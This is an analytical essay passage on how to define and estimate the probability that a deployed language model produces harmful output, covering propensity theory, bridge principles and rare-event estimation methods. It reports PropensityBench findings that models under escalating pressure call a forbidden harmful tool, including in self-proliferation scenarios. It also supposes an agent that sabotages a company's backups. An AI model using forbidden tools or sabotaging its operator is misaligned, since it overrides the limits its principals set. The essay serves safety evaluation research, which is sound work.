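The problem returns when the question is about a product rather than a single conversation. The answer to "How likely is this chatbot to help with a poisoning?" depends on whether the class is all users, users who ask about chemicals, or users who have already mentioned an enemy. None of these classes is uniquely correct. A regulator who wants to know how many people will be harmed needs the probability for all users, while someone deciding whether to interrupt a particular conversation needs the probability for users who have mentioned an enemy, or for a narrower class.

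Repeating a run under the same conditions is also harder when the model has live tools. An engineer can restore a saved conversation exactly, but not yesterday's web or an inbox whose owner has since replied. A run that deletes files changes the conditions for the next run. Someone then has to judge which differences matter before any run can count as a repetition under the long-run theory.

Popper's reasoning also extends beyond the company's software to the person who types the request, who contributes to the outcome just as the person throwing a die does. "The deployed system" is a practical boundary, roughly marking what the operator controls. Strictly, the propensity belongs to the deployed system in a stated context.

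*The propensity theory* (2007) proposes a solution to the reference-class problem that draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causality, which separates setting a condition from observing it. Suppose an operator finds more harmful responses under long system prompts. That could be because companies with riskier customers write longer prompts, in which case lengthening a prompt would not increase harm. To check, the operator should replay the same requests with a longer or shorter prompt and everything else the same. This test excludes descriptions that are only correlated with harm, though it doesn't pick out one correct class.

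### Humphreys's photon

Humphreys objects that causal tendencies don't run backwards in time the way conditional probabilities can. *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances* illustrates this with a photon and a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. Suppose a photon has a 0.8 chance of reaching the mirror and, if it gets there, a 0.5 chance of passing through.

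Passing through happens after reaching the mirror, so it can't influence whether the photon gets there. If propensities are causal tendencies, the photon's propensity to reach the mirror should therefore be 0.8 whether or not it later passes through. Bayes' theorem, which reverses conditional probabilities, gives a different answer:

$$P(\text{reached} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.2} = 1$$

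Only photons that reach the mirror can pass through it, so a photon that passed through reached it with probability 1. The propensity can't be both 0.8 and 1, so Humphreys concludes that propensities don't obey the ordinary rules of probability.

This objection doesn't apply to the harm probability, because it is calculated only from forward probabilities. An analyst works out afterwards that 92% of harmful responses begin with "Sure".

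An engineer could try to make the model compute the backward probability by showing it a harmful response without its first word and asking it to guess the word. The model might give "Sure" a probability of 0.7. That wouldn't contradict the 92%, because the request to guess creates a new context (in Popper's terms, a different experiment) with its own forward distribution.

Gillies (2002), in *Causality, propensity, and bayesian networks*, offers another response to the paradox. He argues that propensities in his sense are not causes, so Humphreys's premise about causal tendencies wouldn't apply to them. Suárez (2014), in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, replies that Gillies's theory still faces a variant of the paradox because it identifies propensities with objective probabilities. The deployed-system view doesn't need to identify the two. It can treat forward probabilities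 as propensities and backward ones as ordinary statistics, which are useful to someone investigating an incident but are not tendencies of anything.

### What the view predicts

If the propensity belongs to the deployed system, the probability of harm should change when an engineer changes the temperature, the system prompt or the tools but not the weights. One example is the gap Kapoor and colleagues found between greedy decoding and random sampling for Mistral-7B.

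Confirming that prediction gives this view little support, though, because someone who thinks the propensity belongs to the weights also expects the numbers to vary with context, just as a glass is more likely to break when hit harder. The size of the changes is better evidence. If a new system prompt or set of tools changes the harm probability as much as replacing the model does, it makes little sense to quote a figure for the model alone.

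How models rank for safety across different set-ups is even better evidence. The deployed-system view gives no reason to expect the safest model in one set-up to be the safest in another, and a model's rate of harmful behaviour in a chat test may be a poor guide to what it does with access to a company's files. If the same models were the worst at every temperature, under every prompt and with every set of tools, that would count heavily against the view. It would then be reasonable to treat the tendency to harm as a property of the model, like the brittleness of a glass. The rest of the set-up would affect whether the model causes harm, as the force of a blow affects whether the glass breaks.

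## The view that output probabilities are not tendencies to act

On the sceptical view, output probabilities are numbers about text. They may be predictions of what somebody would write next, or by-products of training, and neither is obviously an inclination to do anything. A sceptic can accept that 1.3% of a chatbot's responses to some request will be harmful, and that this figure depends on the whole deployed system, but still deny that it measures a tendency to act harmfully.

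### Predictions and by-products of training

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish between distribution estimation, which is matching the frequencies in some body of text, and response prediction, which is giving the best answer to a query. These two jobs for a language model can require different probabilities even when the facts are the same.

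Their example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that estimates the distribution of text should complete "The coin landed on" with heads as often as its training data does, which may be far more often than real coins land heads. A model that has to guess the next toss should put all its probability on heads, because always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, whereas guessing heads on a random 60% of tosses is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Neither probability is the coin's actual chance of heads. To get that, a user could ask the model to state the figure in its answer.

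A modern chatbot's training combines both jobs. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights to raise the probability of whichever token actually came next in a huge collection of text, which is distribution estimation. They then train the model on examples of good answers and reward the responses that people prefer. If only the reward mattered, the best model would give all its probability to the highest-scoring response. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained distribution, so the result is a compromise. With the standard penalty (a measure called KL divergence), the ideal compromise is

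$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,\,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the pretrained probability of response $y$, $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model would follow a dangerous request with harmful text half the time, and a refusal earns $4\beta$ more reward than a harmful response. Training then multiplies the odds of harm by $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, and the harm probability falls from 50% to 1.8%. A sceptic can fairly say that this 1.8% doesn't estimate anything. It is what remains of a frequency in old text after the reward has scaled it down.

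Output probabilities can be badly wrong about the world. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. *Position: Express Your Doubts*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, concludes that nobody should read token probabilities as the probabilities of events. The only method it considers theoretically sound is to have the model state its probabilities in the text of its answer.

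Both papers are about the probabilities of facts, and neither applies the argument to harm. The sceptic has to infer that if the probability of "green" doesn't show how many bananas are green, the probability of harmful text doesn't show how inclined a model is to do harm. But a model's output can be wrong about the colour of bananas because that colour doesn't depend on the model, whereas whether a response is harmful depends on the response itself. When software samples tokens from the raw distribution, harmful text appears at the rate those probabilities imply, whatever the developers trained them to represent.

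Wagner and Abend make the same point about answers in general, describing these probabilities as the distribution from which the actual output can be sampled. They also calculate the probability of an event by adding up the probabilities of all the strings that describe it. The probability of a harmful response is the same kind of sum. However, output probabilities are not the probabilities of what happens after the response. For example, the probability that a model prints a recipe for poison is weak evidence of how many readers will use it.

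The advice in *Position: Express Your Doubts* would be a mistake for harmful text. If a model writes that it gives harmful responses about 0.1% of the time, that sentence is itself an output and could easily be false. The probabilities the software samples from determine the actual rate.

A tendency that arises as a by-product is still a tendency. Breeders selected terriers to kill rats, and terriers may chase cats only as a side effect of this, but they still tend to chase cats. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related argument that describing models as "just" pattern matchers or next-token predictors leads readers to false conclusions about what the models can do.

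In online discussions, some people argue that a language model never produces a response. They say it only predicts one, by assigning probabilities to what various imaginable writers might put next. Separate software then picks a token. Because the model has no part in that choice, they argue, it makes no sense to ask what the model tends to do.

This describes a file of weights well. But if software outside the weights chooses the token, it follows only that the tendency belongs to the weights and that software together, which is already the deployed-system view. The description also fits a purely pretrained model better than a chatbot, because training a chatbot with rewards shifts its probabilities towards responses that raters like and away from accurate prediction.

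### From tokens to beliefs and acts

Another reason for doubt is that a token is not the kind of thing that can be an act. Philosophers have worked out a similar difficulty in detail for beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether researchers can infer a model's confidence in a claim from its output probabilities. Confidence attaches to a proposition, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, whereas the softmax assigns probabilities to tokens such as "Yes". Inferring confidence from token probabilities therefore requires what they call a bridge principle.

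Suppose a user asks whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60. It gives a total of 0.15 to equivalents such as "sure" and "absolutely", 0.15 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.06 to "probably", and 0.04 to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". The bridge principles that Keeling and Street consider give three different degrees of confidence for this case.

| Bridge principle | Calculation | Confidence that Fincher directed it |
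|---|---|---|
| Simple: the probability of "Yes" | 0.60 | 60% |
| Additive: "Yes" plus its equivalents | 0.60 + 0.15 | 75% |
| Normalised: the additive figure as a share of all yes and no answers | 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.15) | 83% |

They reject all of these principles. The simple principle ignores the other ways of saying yes. On the additive principle, the figures for yes and no add up to less than 1, because some of the probability goes to "triangle", which expresses no view about the film. The normalised principle leaves out "triangle", but it also leaves out "probably", which does express a view. There is no obvious way to combine a 6% probability of "probably" with a 60% probability of "Yes". All the figures can also change if the user rewords the question.

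Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are more optimistic. They also reject the plain sum, because a model may avoid the question, for instance by saying that it can't discuss such topics. They define a model's confidence in a proposition $p$ as

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of every response that assents to $p$, including whole phrases, and $ds(p)$ is the total for every response that dissents. This has the same form as the normalised principle.

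Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave hedged answers out of their definition of a model's confidence. In their account, "I am quite sure that Fincher directed it" contains both an assent and a comment on the speaker's own confidence. They want to check whether such comments match the model's confidence, and the check would be circular if the comments helped to define that confidence. This is a reasonable ground for excluding "I am quite sure", but less so for excluding a bare "probably", which contains no separate assent to count. The definition also covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it would fail for a model that can lie.

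The additive form, which both papers reject for belief, is the right choice for harm. If a model answers "triangle" to a question about *Fight Club*, we learn nothing about its confidence, so there is a case for ignoring the answer. But the same answer to a request for a nerve agent is harmless to the user and has to count. Suppose 2% of responses to the request are harmful, 18% are refusals and 80% are gibberish. The user's chance of receiving a harmful response is 2%, but the normalised formula, which leaves out the gibberish, would give 10%.

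Differences between wordings don't undermine the sum either, because two versions of a question are two contexts, each with its own probability of a harmful response. The differences would need explaining if the figures were meant to give a single degree of belief in one proposition.

Keeling and Street expect a model's confidence to be encoded in its weights, so they treat temperature and the sampling method as outside influences that can distort the evidence about it. These settings don't distort the evidence about a tendency to produce harmful text, because they are part of what produces the text. Keeling and Street also accept that, with plain random sampling, the frequencies of one-token answers approach the model's output probabilities over many trials. This is enough to answer the argument that the probabilities are only predictions.

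So a bridge from tokens to harmful text needs only a judge. A bridge from tokens to harmful acts needs more, because a deletion command does no damage until software runs it on a real server. A bridge principle for acts would have to specify which outputs the software executes, with what permissions, and what happens next:

$$P(\text{harmful act} \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, e(y)$$

Here $e(y)$ is the probability that the output $y$ leads to a harmful event in that set-up. If a model has a 2% chance of writing the deletion command, and the software blocks three in four such commands, the chance of a deletion is 0.5%.

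The sceptic is right that the weights don't contain $e(y)$, though an engineer who controls the software can often find it out. The sceptic is also right that the probability of the answer "Yes, I would delete the folder" is not the probability of deleting it. Experiments are needed to show whether the first probability predicts the second.

### One number or a trait

Honest people tend to tell the truth across many situations, including ones where lying would benefit them. Someone who would probably answer one particular question truthfully isn't necessarily honest. If a propensity is a trait in this sense, the probability of an output in a single context can't be a propensity.

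Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form. They begin with item response theory, which test designers use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its standard version, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\theta$ is the candidate's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question and $a$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Because a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, the researchers give each task a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

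$$P(\text{correct}) = A\, \sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\, \sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

They choose $A$ and $a'$ so that the probability is 1 midway between the limits and roughly 0.5 at each limit. In their example of a choice between $10 for certain and two gambles, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. If $a$ is 1, a system at −1 always picks the option with the highest average payout, and a system at 1 picks it about 54% of the time. An extremely cautious system at 3 and an extremely reckless one at −5 each pick it about 4% of the time.

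The researchers could not observe $\theta$ directly, so they had the language model GPT-4.1 estimate the limits for each question from a written scale, then looked for the value of $\theta$ that made a system's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. They did this for four traits, none of which is a tendency to do harm: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (answering questions beyond one's knowledge).

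System prompts changed the traits a great deal. When researchers instructed models to be more or less cautious, extraverted and so on, the measured position usually followed the instruction closely, with correlations of 0.9 or higher in most cases. One model's extraversion barely changed, with a correlation of 0.12. So $\theta$ is mostly a trait of a model with a particular prompt, which favours the deployed-system view over the idea that each set of weights has a fixed character.

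The researchers also tested whether information about propensities helps to predict performance on six existing benchmarks that weren't designed around these traits. They trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right from ratings of the abilities each question requires, and then added ratings of the propensities each question requires. On benchmarks the program hadn't seen, the extra ratings added 0.019 to the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On new questions from benchmarks it had seen, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The gains are modest, and they come from ratings of the questions, not from each model's measured $\theta$, so they are only indirect evidence that a model's traits carry over to other benchmarks.

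The same mathematics could apply to harm, although this is an extrapolation. A harmful act has no obvious upper limit, and without one the formula reduces to the standard curve. Suppose $b$ is how strongly a situation discourages harm, and $a$ is 1. A system at $\theta = 0$ would then act harmfully 1.3% of the time when $b$ is 4.3, and 27% of the time when $b$ is 1. An engineer who had computed the 1.3% could predict the 27% only by knowing both values of $b$ and being right that a single trait explains both cases. The output probabilities for one context can't establish either of these.

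The probabilities are still evidence about traits. A trait shows only in what a system does in particular contexts, and for a text-only system, the output distribution and decoding rule determine how often it does each thing. An exact probability from each of a hundred contexts would be better evidence about a trait than a single response from each.

### Scoring models under pressure

The results of Sehwag and colleagues' PropensityBench show how little a model's behavior in one situation can reveal about its behavior in another. The test gives a model a safe tool that fails and a harmful tool it is forbidden to use. Each run starts with no pressure and then goes through up to 12 levels, each opening with a more urgent message, often from a more senior sender. The model gets up to 12 turns per level. A run counts as harmful if the model calls the forbidden tool even once. A model's score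 is the percentage of harmful runs, averaged over biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and "self-proliferation", which includes copying itself and acquiring resources.

Across 12 models, the average score was 18.6% with no pressure and 46.9% over the full set of levels. The individual results are more revealing. (All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.)

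| Model | No pressure | All pressure levels | All levels, with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |

Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash use the forbidden tool at nearly the same rate. Across all pressure levels, Gemini 2.0 Flash is more than six times as likely to use it. No one could have predicted that difference from the no-pressure rates alone, however precisely they were measured.

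Part of the increase may have nothing to do with pressure, because a longer run gives a model more chances to use the tool. If a model had a constant 4.7% chance of using it at each of the 13 levels (including the one without pressure), about 46.5% of its runs would be harmful, which is almost exactly GPT-4o's score. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half its actual score, so the messages or the repeated errors must have raised that score. It gives 38% for Claude Sonnet 4, three times its actual score, which suggests that a model that doesn't use the tool at one level tends not to use it at later ones. Runs of the same length with neutral messages would separate the effect of pressure from that of extra chances.

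When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warning about its consequences unchanged, O4-mini's score almost quadrupled. If the model had a stable aversion to those consequences, a new name shouldn't have mattered so much. When asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios on average, so their answers were no guide to whether they would use it.

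A PropensityBench score is the frequency with which a model breaks a rule in a chosen set of scenarios where the alternative is failing at the task. Despite the benchmark's name, the score is not an estimate of a latent trait. It is the same kind of quantity as a harm probability, except that it measures tool calls instead of harmful text and covers many contexts instead of one.

### Whether a tendency to act requires a goal

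Sehwag and colleagues assume that the agents in their tests want to complete the task and are not malicious. The most common reason given in the models' outputs for using the forbidden tool was that the task required it. A sceptic might say that a system with no harmful aim can't have a tendency to act harmfully, or that a system with no aims at all can't act.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and treat robust dispositions to act as necessary for having them. This condition doesn't rule out a system that has dispositions to act but no desires. They find strong evidence that models represent the world internally. Models' behaviour in games suggests that their outputs might be stable enough for the pursuit of goals to be the best explanation of them, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think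 the evidence settles this.

They also think that questions about representation are mainly about the language model, while questions about dispositions to act are mainly about the chatbot that developers build by sampling from it. This matches the deployed-system view, although they reach it from the philosophy of mind rather than the philosophy of probability.

In everyday usage, something can have a tendency without having goals. A car with badly aligned wheels, for example, tends to drift to the left. In this sense, a deployed system has a tendency to act harmfully if it causes harm at some rate under stated conditions, and its output probabilities help to determine that rate. A sceptic can reply that drifting isn't acting, because acting requires an intention. On that stricter usage, output probabilities can't show a tendency to act, since a system with intentions and one without could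 have the same probabilities, though the distinction probably matters little to anyone harmed.

A company should care about an agent's intentions before the next deployment, because intentions affect what the agent will do in a new situation. Suppose two agents each delete a company's backups in 1% of runs, one through careless tidying and the other to sabotage the company. If an engineer removes the delete command, the careless agent's rate should fall to almost zero, but the saboteur should sometimes find another method, such as overwriting the files with blanks. The probability of deletion in the original set-up is 1% for both agents, so the engineer can only tell them apart by removing the command and watching what each one does.

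## Whether a harm probability can be computed for real responses

The 1.3% in the two-step example came from a sum over only four possible responses. For a real chatbot, the sum has far too many terms to compute, so researchers have to estimate the result.

### Why the exact sum is out of reach

A vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens allows $|V|^L$ different responses of $L$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 10<sup>940</sup> responses of 200 tokens.

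Nearly all of these responses are extremely improbable, but an engineer can't safely ignore them, because a harm probability of one in a million may be spread over an enormous number of different texts. It would help to know which partial responses are likely to turn out harmful. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that the perfect guide would be the probability that harm follows from each partial response. Before the first token, that probability is the harm probability itself, so computing the guide would require solving the original problem.

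Researchers can compute the exact probability of a bad output in very small cases. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) gave the small model DistilGPT2 the prompt "This man is a" and let it produce two tokens. An output was bad if it contained any token from a list made up mostly of swear words. One run of the model gives the total probability that the first token is on the list. For each possible first token that isn't on the list, another run gives the total probability that the second token is. The whole calculation takes about 50,000 runs, and adding a third token would raise that to about 2.5 billion.

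The word list reduced the computation as much as the short output did. Because a single listed token was enough to make an output bad, Zhao and colleagues could read the probabilities from the softmax without showing any text to a judge. A judge of whole responses would have had to read about 2.5 billion two-token outputs. For longer outputs, of up to 20 and 100 tokens, they estimated the rate of bad outputs from samples.

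An engineer can read the probability of "Sure" directly from a model, but has to estimate the probability of a harmful answer by sampling answers and counting the harmful ones. The harm probability could still be a chance, because physicists also learn how likely a radium atom is to decay by counting decays.

### Repeated sampling

The simplest way to estimate a harm probability is to send the model the same request many times and count the harmful responses. If 10 out of 10,000 are harmful, the estimate is 0.001. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.00048 to 0.0018, so the true figure could easily be half the estimate or nearly twice as high. (The upper end appears as 0.00018 in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which must be a misprint, because that is lower than the estimate itself.)

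When harm is rare, the relative error of an estimate from sampling depends almost entirely on how many harmful responses the sample contains. With $k$ harmful responses, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, or 32% for ten. To reduce it to 10%, a tester needs about a hundred harmful responses. If the harm probability is one in a million, that requires sampling about a hundred million responses.

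If none of the 10,000 responses is harmful, the estimate is zero, but the test establishes only an upper bound. A model with a harm probability of 0.0003 would produce 10,000 harmless responses about 5% of the time, since 0.9997<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.05. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true probability is below about 0.0003. At a million such requests a day, there could still be up to about 300 harmful responses a day.

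Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but it requires very few assumptions. It works for any decoding rule and needs no access to the weights. If the tester samples from the deployed system, the result also includes the effect of the system prompt and filters. Researchers therefore use it to check faster methods.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way to see more harmful responses in the same number of draws. The tester draws from a more harm-prone version of the model and then corrects for the switch. If $p$ is the distribution of the model under test and $q$ that of the harm-prone version, the estimate from $n$ responses $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ is

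$$\hat{H}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, J(x, y_i)$$

where $J$ is again 1 for a harmful response, and the ratio $p/q$ is the response's weight. A response that the harm-prone version produces 25 times as often as the original gets a weight of 1/25, which cancels the excess. The estimate is right on average as long as the harm-prone version gives some probability to every harmful response that the original can produce.

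In the two-step example, the original model begins with "Sure" with probability 0.02. Suppose the harm-prone version does so with probability 0.5, and everything after the first token stays the same. A response that begins with "Sure" then has a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and one that begins with "Sorry" has a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. The harm-prone version gives harmful responses 30% of the time, and the weights restore the correct figure:

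$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.001 \times 1.96 = 0.01298$$

This takes about a sixth as many draws as plain sampling for the same accuracy.

A still more harm-prone version can be worse. If the altered model began with "Sure" 99% of the time, a response beginning with "Sorry" would have a weight of 98, and a harmful response of that kind would turn up only once in 100,000 draws. The method would then need seven or eight times as many draws as plain sampling. A tester might not notice the problem, because nearly every batch of 1,000 draws would miss the harmful responses that begin with "Sorry" and give about the same estimate, close to 0.012, which is slightly too low. In this example the missed responses account for only 8% of the harm, but in a real model they could account for most of it.

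Long responses make this problem worse, because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% at every token, so that each ratio is 1.05, the weight of a 200-token response is about 17,000. A few responses with huge weights can then determine the whole estimate.

*Estimating Tail Risks* is the main test of importance sampling on harmful answers. The researchers used 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The models tested were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4, which are all small and have weights that anyone can download.

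For each request, the researchers compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted samples with the rate in 10,000 ordinary samples. The two generally agreed, and the researchers estimated that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Preparing the harm-prone version is extra work, but the tester can spread that work over all the requests. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts. On 20 leading questions for each, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with flattery, the rarer behaviour.

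The comparison is less informative for the rarest harms because the researchers left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary draws contained no harmful response. Suppose a request's true probability of a harmful response is one in 100,000. The ordinary draws have about a 10% chance of containing a harmful response, and if they do, the measured rate is at least one in 10,000, which is ten times too high. Among very rare harms, the comparison therefore keeps only the requests whose reference figure is too high, and even a perfect estimate would look too low.

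Some of the study's estimates are too small to check with a run of this size. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated harm probability is 5.0 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, or one harmful response in 200 billion. If the harm-prone version missed some kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 gives once in a million times, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 200,000, and 10,000 ordinary draws would still have a 99% chance of containing no harmful response. An estimate like this is evidence that harm is rare, but its exponent is unreliable.

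### Estimates that somebody has checked

Researchers have checked estimates of very small probabilities, but mostly for events much simpler than a harmful answer. In an early example, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran tiny models of one, two and four layers on 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to get reference probabilities as low as 10<sup>−9</sup>. They then tested how well faster methods could estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs.

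Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model would produce a particular token when given random inputs. The inputs were strings of random tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and the models always chose the likeliest next token, so the outputs weren't random. A harm probability is instead for one fixed input and random outputs. Wu and Hilton also acknowledged that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since a developer worried about one token could filter it out.

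Importance sampling gave the best results, but Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need any examples of the rare output. They recorded the model's final internal state for each of many inputs and split each state into two uncorrelated parts. They then combined every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, and calculated how often the artificial states would produce the target token. With 65,536 inputs, that gives about 4.3 billion combinations.

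One argument for such methods uses a program that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling fails, but treating the codes as random makes the probability of that hash easy to estimate. Such a method could be valuable if a model had a harmful behaviour that no altered version brought out. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops another approach based on a model's internal states, and treats estimating the probability of harmful answers to a fixed request as separate, complementary work.

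Yang and colleagues studied random outputs for fixed inputs. They tested importance sampling on more than 300 rare events in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters, comparing the estimates with independent reference probabilities as low as 10<sup>−9</sup>. The easiest events to verify involved the presence of particular tokens. For those with probabilities between 10<sup>−7</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup>, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to prepare the altered model.

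The individual estimates were still rough. For events rarer than 10<sup>−7</sup> on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates, each using 128 draws, fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference value, on average across events. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-billion event from a one-in-a-million event. But the events were simple and the model was very small, so the result gives little reason to trust a figure of 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> for harmful paragraphs from Phi-4.

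Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate responses with the original model rather than an altered one. Their program starts many responses at once, pauses them at intervals, and copies the partial responses that look most likely to become harmful. It drops some of the others to keep the total number constant. Each response carries a share of the total probability, and the program divides that share among any copies.

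Suppose the program starts 100 responses in the two-step example, each with a share of 0.01, and two of them begin with "Sure". The "Sure" group has a total share of 0.02 and the "Sorry" group 0.98. The program changes the numbers to 50 of each but keeps the group totals the same, so each "Sure" response has a share of 0.0004 and each "Sorry" response 0.0196. It then continues them all with the original model. About 30 of the "Sure" responses turn out harmful, so the estimated probability of harm is 30 × 0.0004 = 0.012. Plain sampling would have produced one or two harmful responses out of 100.

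Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the program groups the responses. A poor grouping only makes it noisier. But a single estimate can still be wrong. There is a 13% chance that none of the 100 responses begins with "Sure", in which case the program has no such response to copy and will probably report zero.

### Bounded enumeration

Kapoor and colleagues' program builds a tree of the most likely continuations instead of drawing random samples. At each step, it sorts the possible next tokens by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 99%, or until it has kept a maximum number of tokens. It repeats this for each token it keeps, and stops at a fixed length. A judge then labels the text at the end of every branch, and the program adds up the probabilities of the harmful continuations.

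In the two-step example with a share of 99%, the program keeps both first tokens, because "Sorry" alone has a probability of only 0.98. After "Sure", it keeps both continuations. After "Sorry", the harmless continuation alone has a probability of 0.999, so the program drops the harmful one. The computed harm probability is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, slightly less than the true 0.01298.

The result can be too low but not too high, because the program doesn't scale up the remaining probabilities to make up for what it dropped. It treats the dropped branches as unknown, so adding their total probability to the result gives an upper bound. In the example, the dropped probability is 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098, so the true figure lies between 0.012 and 0.01298. With a share of 90%, the program would drop "Sure" at the first step and then the harmful continuation of "Sorry", giving a lower bound of zero and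 an upper bound of about 0.021.

The gap between the bounds can become very wide in long responses. If the program keeps at least a share $\alpha$ of the probability at every step, it covers at least $\alpha^L$ of the total after $L$ tokens.

| Share kept at each step | Covered after 8 tokens | After 20 tokens | After 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.12 | less than 0.000000001 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
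| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

If each step keeps at least 0.9 of the probability, the dropped branches could hold up to 88% of the total after 20 tokens. Keeping a larger share requires more branches, and even a tree that splits in two at each token has about a million branches after 20 tokens and about 10<sup>60</sup> after 200.

Kapoor and colleagues describe settings that aim to cover 99% of the probability at each step, keep at most two tokens per step, and stop after eight tokens, which gives at most 256 branches per request. The two likeliest tokens often have less than 99% of the probability between them, so the two-token limit can invalidate the 92% guarantee in the table. The program can still calculate afterwards how much probability it covered.

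Because the responses are only eight tokens long, the judge labels openings such as "Sure, here is a guide to", not full answers. A model that starts this way may still go on to write something useless or refuse. The result is therefore a lower bound on the probability of openings that the judge labels harmful, but not strictly a lower bound on the probability of harmful answers.

This method produced the 0.211 for Mistral-7B, against 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models that also refused every request under greedy decoding. The high figure is more informative because the program found branches that the judge labelled harmful and whose total probability was large. The 0.004 could mean that harmful openings are rare, or that many of them were in branches the program dropped.

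Bounded enumeration is poorly suited to measuring rare harm because it drops unlikely tokens first. It has no sampling error, but plain sampling is accurate enough when harm is common. If the true probability were 0.211, an estimate from 100 samples would typically be within about 0.04 of it.

### How the judge affects the number

These methods all estimate how often the judge labels a response harmful, which may not be how often responses are harmful. If the judge misses a share $m$ of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the measured probability is

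$$H_{\text{measured}} = (1 - m)\,H + f\,(1 - H)$$

Suppose the true probability of a harmful response is 0.001, and the judge misses one harmful response in ten and wrongly flags one harmless response in a hundred. The measured probability would then be 0.0009 + 0.00999, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the true value. With more samples, the estimate would converge to 0.011 rather than 0.001.

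When harm is rare, false alarms matter more than misses because there are far more harmless responses to flag by mistake than harmful ones to miss. If a judge wrongly flagged one refusal in a million, counting its labels could not measure a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup>. The two judges that Larsen compared disagreed far more often than once in a million responses, though many of the disputed responses were probably borderline cases of partial compliance.

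With plain sampling, people can read every response the judge flags, since there will be few if harm is rare. This removes most false alarms, but misses are harder to correct because they are among thousands of refusals. Importance sampling makes false alarms more damaging. In the two-step example, a harmless "Sorry" response that the judge wrongly flags has a weight of 1.96, so it raises the estimate as much as 49 harmful responses that begin with "Sure".

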